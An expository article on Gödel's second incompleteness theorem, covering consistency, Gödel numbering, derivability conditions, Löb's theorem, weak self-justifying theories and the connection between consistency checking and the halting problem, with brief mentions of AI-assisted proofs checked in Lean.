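# Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and whether people can verify that their theories are consistent

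## What does it mean for a theory to be consistent, and what did Gödel prove about it?

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem in 1931. It concerns formal theories, which are systems of axioms and rules from which people or machines derive theorems step by step. A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Roughly, Gödel proved that a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove a certain arithmetical sentence that expresses the theory's own consistency. The theorem applies to the axioms on which mathematicians base almost all of their subject, and many people therefore conclude that nobody can know mathematics to be free of contradiction. Others apply it to human minds, or cite it to explain why science is fallible. Whether any of this follows depends on the technical meanings of the terms, which are narrower than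 the everyday ones.

### Theories and proofs as texts

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out mechanically, one step after another. It halts if it finishes after finitely many steps. Otherwise it runs forever.

A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules for which a program can check whether a given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. The last sentence is the theorem. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". In a Washington lecture (in *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, edited by von Plato), Gödel explained that the rules concern only the outward shape of the formulas, so a person who didn't know what they meant could still apply the rules. "T proves A" means that a proof of A in the theory T exists,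 whether or not anybody has written it down.

People can check a proof without understanding it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers thin out. Alpöge released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and two organisations from the Lean community endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof came with no readable version, and Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

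Two formal theories matter most here. The first, Peano arithmetic (PA), is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is "first-order", meaning that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers. Its vocabulary has a sign for zero, a stroke for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical signs. A few axioms give basic facts, such as that 0 is not the next number after any number. The rest are axioms of induction: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that the vocabulary can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can easily recognise them.

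The other theory is ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory with the axiom of choice (ZF is the same theory without that axiom). Its axioms are about sets, and mathematicians can define numbers, functions and spaces as sets. ZFC is more than enough for deriving all ordinary mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. People who worry about whether "mathematics" is consistent usually mean ZFC.

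### What one contradiction does

A theory that proves a contradiction proves every sentence. Suppose T proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence. Since T proves A, it also proves "A or B". From this and not-A, T proves B. The same argument shows that T proves not-B and 0=1.

This is why logicians can define consistency in several equivalent ways. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, lists three: no sentence is provable along with its negation; some fixed absurdity is unprovable; at least one sentence is unprovable. Gödel used the last of these in 1931. For theories of arithmetic, the usual absurdity is 0=1, so T is consistent exactly when no proof in T ends in 0=1.

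### Goldbach's conjecture and its negation

In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested, in a letter to Leonhard Euler, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check any one even number by trying all the pairs that add up to it. For example, 20 passes because 3 and 17 are prime. Goldbach's conjecture is therefore a universal (or Π1) sentence, meaning one of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". One failing number would refute it, but checking finitely many numbers can't prove it. The conjecture is still open, although 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a team working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats.

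The negation of Goldbach's conjecture is an existential (Σ1) sentence, meaning it has the form "some number passes this mechanical check". A single number that passes proves such a sentence. "This program halts" is also existential, because it means "there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped".

Even the basic axioms of PA, without induction, suffice to prove every true existential sentence. The proof is the written-out calculation showing that a particular number passes the check. True universal sentences have no such guarantee, because checking every number would never end. As von Plato points out, Gödel was already describing the sentences that his theories could not decide as having "the character of Goldbach or Fermat" in his notebooks from 1930.

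### Consistency is weaker than soundness

A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, since 0=1 is false. A consistent theory need not be sound, and the difference between universal and existential sentences shows how much consistency guarantees.

A consistent theory that includes the basic axioms of PA proves no false universal sentence, where a universal sentence is a claim that every number passes some check that can be done by calculation. If it proved a false one, some number would fail the check, and the theory would also prove that failure by calculation, which would be a contradiction. Consistency does not rule out proving a false existential sentence, however. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, an essay hosted by McGill University, gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture being true while ZFC, though consistent, proves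 that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Each actual even number greater than 2 would pass the check, so ZFC's false theorem would never lead to a contradiction.

Hardly any mathematician thinks ZFC is like that. But anyone who trusts ZFC's theorems about numbers relies on more than its consistency, so a consistency proof, if there were one, would justify only part of that trust.

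### Turning proofs into numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent if none of its proofs ends in 0=1. That is a claim about texts, but PA's sentences are about numbers. To ask whether PA proves its own consistency, we need a sentence about numbers that expresses this claim. Gödel constructed one by assigning a number to each text.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes a simple version of the method. Each symbol first gets its own number: 0 gets 1, the stroke ′ gets 2, the equals sign gets 5, the arrow for "if … then" gets 8, and so on. To encode a string of symbols as one number, Gödel took the prime numbers in order, raised each to the power of the corresponding symbol number, and multiplied the results. Joining the symbol numbers would be ambiguous, as Bischoff (2026) shows in *How Gödel numbers turn mathematical laws against themselves*. In that article's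 slightly different list, "0 + 0 = 0" becomes 6, 11, 6, 5, 6. Joined, these make 611656, which could also be split as 6, 1, 1, 6, 5, 6, a different string of symbols.

| Text | Symbol numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0′ (the number 1) | 1, 2 | 2¹ × 3² = 18 |
| 0=0 | 1, 5, 1 | 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430 |
| 0=0′ (that is, 0=1) | 1, 5, 1, 2 | 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070 |

Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, so the code determines the text. Anyone can factor 18 as 2¹ × 3², read off the exponents 1 and 2, and recover the text 0′.

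Facts about texts now become facts about numbers. In his lecture notes *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Sider gives the example that a text has exactly one symbol if and only if its code is divisible by 2 and by no other prime. A program can also check whether a line follows by modus ponens from two others by factoring the three lines' codes and comparing exponents. Leaving brackets aside, the exponents in the code of "if Q then R" are those in Q's code, then an 8, then those in R's code.

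A proof is a list of sentences, each with its own code, so it can be coded the same way, by raising successive primes to those codes and multiplying the results. The one-line text 0=0 becomes 2²⁴³⁰, a number of 732 digits. Codes of real proofs are enormous, but nobody has to write them down. A program can check whether y is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code x, and PA's vocabulary can express this relation between the two numbers. The program decodes y into lines, checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, and checks that the last line's code, which is the exponent of the largest prime in y, is x.

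Con(T), the consistency sentence of T, is the arithmetical sentence "no number is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code 119,070", where 119,070 is the code of 0=1. It is a universal sentence, of the same kind as Goldbach's conjecture. If T is inconsistent, the code of any actual derivation of 0=1 in T is a counterexample to Con(T).

### The theorem

The logician Solomon Feferman gave a precise version in 1960, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. In slightly plainer words, let T be a consistent theory that meets three conditions:

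1. A program can list T's axioms.
2. T contains enough arithmetic. All of PA is more than enough.
3. Con(T) is built in the natural way, from an existential formula that picks out T's axioms and a standard formula for what follows from axioms by logic.

Then T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel's original version of the second theorem is Proposition XI of his 1931 paper *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems I*. It covers one particular theory of numbers and sets of numbers, along with extensions of that theory by mechanically recognisable axioms. By his first incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory of this kind has some sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Gödel only outlined the proof of the second theorem, which carries out part of the argument for the first inside the theory itself. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published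 the first detailed proof in 1939.

Every condition is needed. Without the requirement that a program can list the axioms, a theory could have every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. That theory is consistent and settles every arithmetical question, but no program can list its axioms, so nobody could use it to check a proof.

A theory needs only a little arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. The standard proofs work for a weak fragment of PA with very limited induction, and they cover ZFC because numbers are definable as sets. Some interesting theories don't contain enough arithmetic. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its vocabulary. So is Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which has both operations but no way to single out the whole numbers. Both theories are counterexamples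 to the claim in Wolchover's *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026) that "no formal system of mathematics" can ever be complete.

The demand for a natural consistency sentence is the least obvious of the three, and dropping it makes the theorem false. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser introduced a modified notion of proof, in which a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. If T is consistent, the same sentences are provable in both senses. Yet T does prove that 0=1 has no proof in Rosser's sense. T has a proof of "0 is not 1", with some code k, so a proof of 0=1 that counted would need a code no larger than k. T can check by ordinary calculation that none of those finitely many numbers codes a proof of 0=1. But Rosser's sentence is also true of some inconsistent theories, namely those in which a proof of "0 is not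 1" comes before every proof of 0=1, so proving it does not show that T is consistent. Other choices can also change the outcome. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) lists five choices on which the theorem depends, including the numbering of texts and the formula that describes the axioms.

The gap between a formal sentence and what people take it to mean also causes problems outside logic. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted to Lean a sentence that looks like Goldbach's conjecture but replaces exact equality with a subtraction that never goes below zero. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checks accepted the proof because it correctly proves the altered sentence, which is not Goldbach's conjecture. In the case of Con(T), a badly chosen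 sentence can make an unprovable claim look provable.

The theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. Add to ZFC the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", that is, the negation of Con(ZFC). If this led to a contradiction, ZFC would prove Con(ZFC), which by the theorem is impossible if ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the enlarged theory is also consistent, but it proves a falsehood. This can happen because of nonstandard models, structures that satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a structure, one of the extra elements can satisfy the definition of "the code of a proof of 0=1". Because that element is not an actual natural number, it does not encode an actual proof.

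### Three claims that sound alike

"T is consistent" means that no list of sentences obeying T's rules ends in 0=1, which is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. "T proves Con(T)" means that some list of sentences obeying T's rules ends in Con(T). "We have good reason to believe that T is consistent" is a claim about people and their evidence. Popular accounts tend to confuse these claims. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* (2020) states the result as "no candidate set of axioms can ever prove its own consistency", which leaves out the assumption that the axioms are consistent.

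That assumption matters because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency sentence. A proof of Con(T) in T would therefore be no evidence that T is consistent. By the theorem, it would show that T is inconsistent. For example, a proof of Con(ZFC) in ZFC would show that ZFC is inconsistent.

PA does not prove Con(PA), but ZFC does, and most mathematicians regard PA's consistency as beyond reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theorem concerns derivability in a given theory, and that conclusive arguments for consistency are possible for many theories. The theory that supplies the proof does not have to be stronger overall. The essay *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* gives a deliberately trivial example, a basic theory of arithmetic with Con(ZFC) added as an axiom. This theory proves Con(ZFC) in one line, and it is neither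 stronger nor weaker than ZFC, since each proves things that the other does not. The proof would not reassure anyone that ZFC is consistent, but it shows that a statement unprovable in ZFC can be provable in another theory.

The theorem implies that nobody can know that ZFC is consistent only if we add a further premise, that people can know an arithmetical sentence only if ZFC proves it. According to the essay, there is no obvious reason to accept this premise. One could equally hold that people do know ZFC to be consistent, and that the theorem shows they know an arithmetical truth ZFC cannot prove. The essay concedes, however, that there will most likely never be an argument for ZFC's consistency that most mathematicians accept as definitive, because ZFC already suffices to formalise all the reasoning they regard as unproblematic.

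## Why can no consistent theory of this kind prove its own consistency?

One short proof of the second theorem uses a program that searches for a proof about itself. *A Simple Proof of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Using Turing Machines* (defuse.ca, 2024) gives this proof for theories such as ZFC, in which texts and programs are easy to describe. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) presents an essay by Sebastian Oberhoff that derives Gödel's and Rosser's theorems by reasoning about programs, and remarks that logicians fully understood this material in the 1930s.

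### A program that searches for a proof about itself

Let T be PA, ZFC or any other formal theory with enough arithmetic. Consider a program S that takes the text of a program X as input. S goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof in T of the sentence "X never halts when it runs on its own text". S halts as soon as it finds such a proof, and runs forever if there is none.

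We can give S its own text as input and call this run M. M searches for a proof in T of "M never halts", and halts if it finds one. Checking each text takes finitely many steps, so M will find a proof if one exists. M therefore halts exactly if T proves "M never halts".

M halts only if it finds a proof in T of "M never halts". If M does halt, then "M halts" is a true existential sentence, and T proves every true existential sentence. In this case the proof is the record of M's run, written out step by step. T then proves both "M halts" and "M never halts", so T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, M never halts.

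This gives half of Gödel's first theorem. If T is consistent, "M never halts" is true, but T does not prove it, because a proof in T would make M halt.

The argument from "T is consistent" to "M never halts" involves only texts, proofs and the steps of a program, and T has enough arithmetic to formalize all of it. T therefore proves the sentence "if Con(T), then M never halts". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove "M never halts" by modus ponens. M would eventually find that proof and halt, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

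The construction closely resembles the usual proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

### The three derivability conditions

The claim that T can carry out the argument takes up one sentence in defuse.ca's proof. For arithmetic it is where most of the work lies. Write Prov(A) for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T", so that Con(T) is the negation of Prov(0=1). Hilbert and Bernays used an awkward set of conditions on Prov in their proof of 1939. The logician Martin Löb published the list that is now standard in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

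- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- **D2.** T proves "if Prov(if A then B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B)".
- **D3.** T proves "if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A))".

D1 holds because an actual proof of A has a code, and T can confirm by calculation that the code passes the check. D2 holds because writing a proof of "if A then B", then a proof of A, and then B as the last line gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of T. It requires T to prove something about all proofs, which usually takes some induction.

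Let H stand for "M halts". The table derives "if Con(T), then M never halts" inside T.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H if and only if Prov(not-H) | This is how M works |
| 2 | If Prov(not-H), then Prov(Prov(not-H)) | D3 |
| 3 | Prov(if Prov(not-H), then H) | D1, applied to half of line 1 |
| 4 | If Prov(not-H), then Prov(H) | D2, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | If Prov(H) and Prov(not-H), then Prov(0=1) | D1 and D2, since H and not-H together imply 0=1 |
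| 6 | If H, then Prov(0=1) | Lines 1, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | If Con(T), then not-H | Line 6, reversed |

Now suppose that T proves Con(T). By line 7, T proves not-H. By D1, T then proves Prov(not-H), and by line 1 it proves H. So T is inconsistent.

Gödel's own proof uses a sentence G such that T proves "G is true if and only if T does not prove G". By line 1, "M never halts" is such a sentence. T also proves that "M never halts" is equivalent to Con(T). Line 7 gives one direction. For the other direction, if T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "M never halts", so M would halt.

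### Löb's theorem

Löb's interest in these conditions came from a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Take a sentence that T proves to be equivalent to its own provability. Does T prove it? Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, recounts that Georg Kreisel replied that it depends on how one formalises provability. Löb found that under D1, D2 and D3 the answer is always yes, because of a more general result:

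**Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if Prov(A), then A", then T proves A.

*An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) presents the second incompleteness theorem as a corollary. T proves that 0 is not 1, so the sentence "if Prov(0=1), then 0=1" is equivalent in T to Con(T). If T proves Con(T), it therefore proves this sentence, and by Löb's theorem it also proves 0=1, which makes it inconsistent.

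The second theorem also implies Löb's theorem, which says that if T does not prove A, then T does not prove "if Prov(A), then A". Suppose T does not prove A. Then T with not-A as an extra axiom is consistent, so by the second theorem it does not prove its own consistency. This enlarged theory is consistent exactly if A has no proof in T. So T cannot derive from not-A that A has no proof in T, which means that T does not prove "if Prov(A), then A".

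By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only for sentences A that it already proves. Someone who accepts that T cannot prove its own consistency therefore cannot fall back on having T prove this for other sentences that matter.

### The proof in Lean

Proof-checking programs have now confirmed all the details that textbooks leave out. Shankar began this work in 1986, but for decades nobody had a complete version of the second theorem for arithmetic. O'Connor's version assumed several facts that the proof needs, and Paulson's used finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) reports a complete proof in Lean, finished in September 2024, that stays within arithmetic throughout. It applies to every consistent theory of arithmetic that has mechanically recognisable axioms and includes the fragment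 of PA that allows induction only for existential properties.

The difficulty was that Lean is a formal system, the theory T is a formal system described in Lean, and T has to prove things about proofs in T. Writing out formal proofs in T would have been unmanageable, so Saitou and Noguchi instead showed that the required sentences hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Gödel's earlier completeness theorem guarantees that any such sentence has a proof. They then derived the second theorem from D1, D2, D3 and the further assumption that, for every property of numbers that T can express, T proves of some sentence that it is true if and only if its own code has that property. By line 1 of the table, "M never halts" is such a sentence for the property of not being the code of a theorem. They proved separately that the theories in question meet this assumption, and checked that the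 usual definition of Prov meets D1, D2 and D3.

If T proves no false existential sentence, then T neither proves nor refutes Con(T). Consistency alone does not guarantee this, since the theory from the previous section that adds "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC proves the negation of its own consistency sentence.

These results are conditional, so people can accept them without knowing that T is consistent. Lean's logic includes arithmetic, so if that logic is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency sentence either.

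### Theories that cannot code their own proofs

The proof requires T to express facts about its own proofs. Some useful theories can't, including the two complete theories from the previous section, the theory of addition without multiplication and Tarski's theory of the real numbers. Presburger in 1929 and Tarski in 1948, respectively, showed that these are also decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. Tarski showed the same for Euclidean geometry.

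With addition alone, a formula can only pick out sets of numbers that eventually repeat at regular intervals, such as the even numbers, so no formula picks out the square numbers or the codes of proofs. In Tarski's theory, a formula can only pick out finitely many points and intervals on the number line, so it can't pick out the whole numbers. If either theory could express "this program halts" for every program, the program that decides its sentences would also decide which programs halt, which is impossible.

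So these theories have no sentence Con(T) that they could prove or fail to prove. We can still verify that they are consistent by proving that the decision program works, then running it on 0=1 and seeing that 0=1 is not a theorem. But the proof about the program belongs to ordinary mathematics, outside the theory.

### Willard's theories

The logician Dan Willard looked for theories that can express their own consistency but are weak enough to prove it. Willard (2018), *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, reviews 25 years of this work. He calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and has its own consistency as an axiom or theorem.

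The consistency axiom refers to the theory it is added to: "there is no proof of 0=1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". Logicians can write such an axiom for almost any theory, but it is usually useless. Adding one to PA, for example, produces a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by the second theorem. Willard found theories that stay consistent when such an axiom is added.

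What they give up is the assumption that numbers can always grow. PA proves that any two numbers have a product. Willard's theories treat "x times y equals z" as a relation between three numbers, and they do not prove that there is a suitable z for every x and y. How much more they lose depends on the rules of proof:

- If proofs follow the semantic tableaux method, which breaks sentences into parts and has no modus ponens, the theory can still prove that every number has a next number and that any two numbers have a sum.
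- If proofs may use modus ponens in the ordinary way, the theory cannot even prove that every number has a next number.

Products matter because, in a compact numbering, joining two proofs end to end roughly multiplies their codes. A theory that cannot prove that products always exist therefore has trouble proving that any two proofs can be combined into a longer one, which D2 requires.

There is little room for improvement. Pudlák and Solovay showed that a theory with ordinary proofs cannot prove its own consistency if it proves a few basic laws and that every number has a next number. Willard's earlier paper, *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), reports that his results for tableaux proofs no longer hold once he adds the axiom that products always exist.

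These theories still prove counterparts, in a modified vocabulary, of all the universal theorems of PA. They have no short proofs that enormous numbers such as 2^(2^100) exist, but Willard argues that engineering doesn't need such numbers, and he may well be right. However, a theory's internal proof of its own consistency gives no reason to trust the theory, because the proof only quotes an axiom, and anyone who doubted the other axioms would have no reason to accept this one. The support for believing the theory consistent comes from Willard's own proof, which he gives outside the theory, in ordinary mathematics.

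### Robinson's arithmetic

Robinson's arithmetic consists of the basic axioms of PA without induction. In it, every number has a next number, and any two numbers have a sum and a product. But it does not prove that x+y always equals y+x, and it is too weak to prove simple general facts about proofs, such as D2 and D3. The argument in the table therefore does not work for Robinson's arithmetic.

In 1976 Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved that Robinson's arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, at least for one natural way of coding proofs. They in fact proved a much stronger result, which Visser states using a toy theory with only two sentences, "0=1" and "if 0=1, then 0=1". The second sentence is its only axiom, and modus ponens is its only rule. Nobody can derive 0=1 in it, because the first line reading "0=1" would have to follow from an earlier line reading "0=1". Yet Robinson's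 arithmetic does not prove that the toy theory is consistent, and neither does a stronger theory that includes the usual algebraic laws.

Bezboruah and Shepherdson showed this by building a nonstandard model in which one of the extra elements codes a faulty "proof". The "proof" begins with an endless run of copies of the axiom and ends with a run of lines reading "0=1" that has a last line but no first. Each of these lines follows from an earlier one, so every line obeys the rules. Induction would rule the model out, because it implies that if some number has a property, there is a smallest number with that property, so there would have to be a first line reading "0=1".

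Kreisel objected that such a result means nothing. In his view, a formula expresses provability in a theory only if the theory can prove basic facts such as D2 about it, and Robinson's arithmetic can't. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this and described their result as a technical challenge. Visser rejects the objection because the consistency sentence is about the natural numbers, and he sees no reason why its meaning should depend on the theory used to try to prove it. When mathematicians ask whether a theorem has a proof without the axiom of choice, nobody objects that the theorem would then mean something else. He adds that conditions like D1, D2 and D3 cannot by themselves define provability, since the property "x equals x" also satisfies them.

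Visser's argument seems right, but it matters less for Robinson's arithmetic than it did in 1976, because Pudlák has since reached the same conclusion by a method close to Gödel's. Within Robinson's arithmetic one can define a collection of numbers that obeys many more laws than the axioms guarantee for all numbers. Con(T) is a universal sentence, so if it holds for all numbers, it holds for those in the collection. A proof of Con(T) in Robinson's arithmetic would therefore carry over to the collection, where the usual argument works and leads to a contradiction.

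Pudlák's method works for a wide range of codings. Bezboruah and Shepherdson's method depends more heavily on the coding, but it covers a theory that is even weaker than Robinson's arithmetic and that Pudlák's method can't handle. Visser extends Bezboruah and Shepherdson's method to a coding that represents texts by two-by-two tables of numbers, and he developed the proof of the main lemma with ChatGPT.

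### Consistency sentences that T does prove

One can also keep the theory and change the definition of a proof. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, describes an example by Mostowski in which a text counts as a proof only if it is an ordinary proof of something other than 0=1. If T is consistent, this excludes no proofs, so the same sentences are provable as before. PA trivially proves that no proof of 0=1 counts. But it proves this about every theory, including inconsistent ones, so the result is no evidence that any of them is consistent.

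D2, the condition on joining proofs, fails here. If T were inconsistent, "if 0=0, then 0=1" and "0=0" would both have proofs that count, but "0=1" would have none. To prove D2 for the altered notion, T would have to prove that this case does not occur.

In Rosser's version, from the previous section, a proof of A counts only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code. Even Robinson's arithmetic proves that it has no proof of 0=1 that counts in this sense, which is an exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*. Joining proofs can be a problem here too. When A and "if A then B" both have proofs that count, the combined proof of B has a larger code than either, and T cannot prove that no proof of not-B has a smaller code than the combined proof.

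Kurahashi notes that some variants of Rosser's notion satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3, but that none satisfies both. If one did, Löb's theorem would apply, and T could not prove the resulting consistency sentence.

Rosser's sentence gives no reason to believe that T is consistent, because it is also true of some inconsistent theories (see the previous section). It would show that T is consistent only if Rosser's notion of proof agreed with the ordinary one, which happens exactly when T is consistent.

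Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, asked whether the second theorem holds for every correct definition of a theory's axioms. He found a counterexample, which he explains in a later memoir, *My route to arithmetization*. It changes the list of axioms but not the rules of proof. He took PA's axioms in order and kept an axiom on the list only if it and all the axioms before it are consistent together. If PA is consistent, the new list contains exactly the axioms of PA. PA proves that the new list is consistent, because the list by definition stops before any contradiction can arise.

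That is like being told that the longest safe stretch of a road is safe, without being told whether it covers the whole road. It leaves open whether the list includes all of PA's axioms, which it does only if PA is consistent. D3 fails for Feferman's list. A finite check can confirm that an axiom is on the ordinary list, but confirming that an axiom is on Feferman's list requires establishing that infinitely many texts are not proofs of a contradiction.

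For each of its axioms, PA proves that the axiom belongs on Feferman's list, because PA proves the consistency of each finite collection of its own axioms. But PA does not prove the single statement that all its axioms belong on the list. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) builds on this gap with "selector proofs", programs that produce a proof of each instance of a claim. Feferman later noticed that his trick depends on the gap. If some finite part of PA is enough to confirm every axiom on a list, PA does not prove that the list is consistent, however the list is defined.

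Some altered notions of proof give a weaker consistency sentence that is still unprovable. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (Henk and Pakhomov, 2016) studies one that uses an extraordinarily fast-growing function. PA consists of infinitely many fragments, each allowing induction for more complicated properties than the one before. A "slow" proof may use the nth fragment only if the function has a value at n. The function has a value at every n, so exactly the theorems of PA have slow proofs, but PA cannot prove that the function has a value at every n.

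PA does not prove even the sentence "there is no slow proof of 0=1", which is weaker than Con(PA). The definition of a slow proof does not refer to consistency, and slow provability satisfies all three derivability conditions. In the examples of Mostowski, Rosser and Feferman, by contrast, the definition of a proof excludes contradictions in advance, which is why T can prove that there are none.

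Feferman's list gains little, as a result from June 2026 shows. Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026), in *On Some Generalizations of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, study definitions of a theory's axioms that are more complex than existential ones. With such a definition, a theory may prove that it is consistent, but if its theorems of a certain kind are all true, it cannot prove that they are. For Feferman's list, this implies that PA does not prove "every existential sentence that follows from the listed axioms is true". So although PA proves that 0=1 does not follow from the list, it cannot prove that every program halts if the listed axioms imply that it does.

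## Is checking a theory for consistency the same problem as the halting problem?

The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any given program, whether it eventually stops. Checking theories for consistency is the same problem in the sense that a general method for either would give a general method for the other. Neither method exists. A problem without a general solution can still have many instances that people can solve, so this doesn't show that nobody can check whether ZFC is consistent.

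### A program that searches for contradictions

Let T be a formal theory of the kind Gödel's theorem covers, and let C be a program that goes through all possible texts, shortest first, checking whether each is a proof in T of 0=1. C halts only if it finds one. There are finitely many texts of each length, so C eventually reaches every text. If T is inconsistent, some text is a proof of 0=1, and C will find it and halt. So T is consistent exactly when C never halts, and anyone who could tell whether any given program halts could also tell whether any such theory is consistent.

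C is simpler than the program M from the previous section, which searches for a proof about itself. "C never halts" is Con(T) stated in terms of programs, so the second theorem directly implies that if T is consistent, T does not prove that C never halts.

Writing the program C is more tedious than difficult. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson estimates that a version for ZFC might take thousands of lines in an ordinary programming language, because it has to include the axioms of set theory and the rules of logic.

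### Why no program solves the halting problem

Suppose someone claims that a program D solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program X, D should determine in finitely many steps whether X halts when it runs on its own text. We can then write a program E that takes the text of X and runs D on it. If D answers that X halts, E loops forever, and if D answers that X runs forever, E halts.

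When E runs on its own text, it loops forever if D answers that E halts, and it halts if D answers that E runs forever. If D never answers, D has also failed. So D fails on at least one program, and the same construction works against every other candidate.

E takes an input and C does not, but this makes no difference because we can write the input into the program. A method that works for programs without input would therefore also work for E running on its own text.

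Alan Turing (1936) proved a result of this kind in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, for machines that print the digits of a number. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints digits forever, and showed that no machine can recognise all and only the circle-free ones. He remarked that his conclusions were "superficially similar" to Gödel's. Proof-checking programs such as Rocq, formerly called Coq, can now confirm the modern version. *Mechanizing Undecidable Properties of Rewriting Systems using the Rocq Prover* (Dudenhefner, 2026) teaches a Rocq proof of it for very simple machines.

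### From programs back to theories

Conversely, we can turn any question about halting into a question about consistency. For any program P, we add the axiom "P never halts" to Robinson's arithmetic (PA without induction).

- If P halts, Robinson's arithmetic proves "P halts", because it proves every true existential sentence. The enlarged theory then contradicts itself.
- If P never halts, the new axiom is true, and so are the axioms of Robinson's arithmetic. Everything that follows from true axioms is true, so 0=1 does not follow, and the enlarged theory is consistent.

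The enlarged theory is therefore consistent exactly when P never halts. For example, let P check the even numbers above 2 in order and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Then "P never halts" is Goldbach's conjecture, and adding it to Robinson's arithmetic as an axiom gives a consistent theory exactly when the conjecture is true. A general method for checking consistency could be used to settle the conjecture and every other universal sentence.

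There is no general method for checking whether a theory is consistent, since it would solve the halting problem. This holds even for theories with only a few axioms. Robinson's arithmetic has finitely many, so we can join them and "P never halts" with "and" into a single sentence, which is contradictory exactly if P halts. No program can therefore tell, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is contradictory. A sentence follows from logic alone exactly if its negation is contradictory, so no program can always tell whether a sentence follows from logic alone either. Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem") had asked for a method of doing this, and Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed in 1936 that none exists.

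### What a search can confirm

If a theory is inconsistent, C will eventually find a contradiction, and anyone can then check the proof line by line. If the theory is consistent, C can never report this, because however long it has run, the next text it checks might be a proof of 0=1.

No program could remove the imbalance. Suppose some program halted for every consistent theory and for no inconsistent one. Given any theory, we could run this program and C side by side, alternating steps, and whichever halted would tell us whether the theory is consistent. But no general method for checking consistency exists. So any program that certifies only consistent theories must fail to certify some consistent theories.

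For the same reason, no program can compute from a theory's axioms how long to search for a contradiction before concluding that there is none. Such a program would let us decide whether any theory is consistent by searching for that long and then stopping. Some short lists of axioms must therefore lead to a contradiction only through extremely long proofs.

### What this leaves open about a single theory

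Logicians use "undecidable" in two ways, and confusing them makes the theorems look stronger than they are. A *problem*, such as the halting problem, is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly. A *sentence* is undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Con(ZFC) is undecidable in ZFC in this second sense, provided that ZFC proves no false existential sentence.

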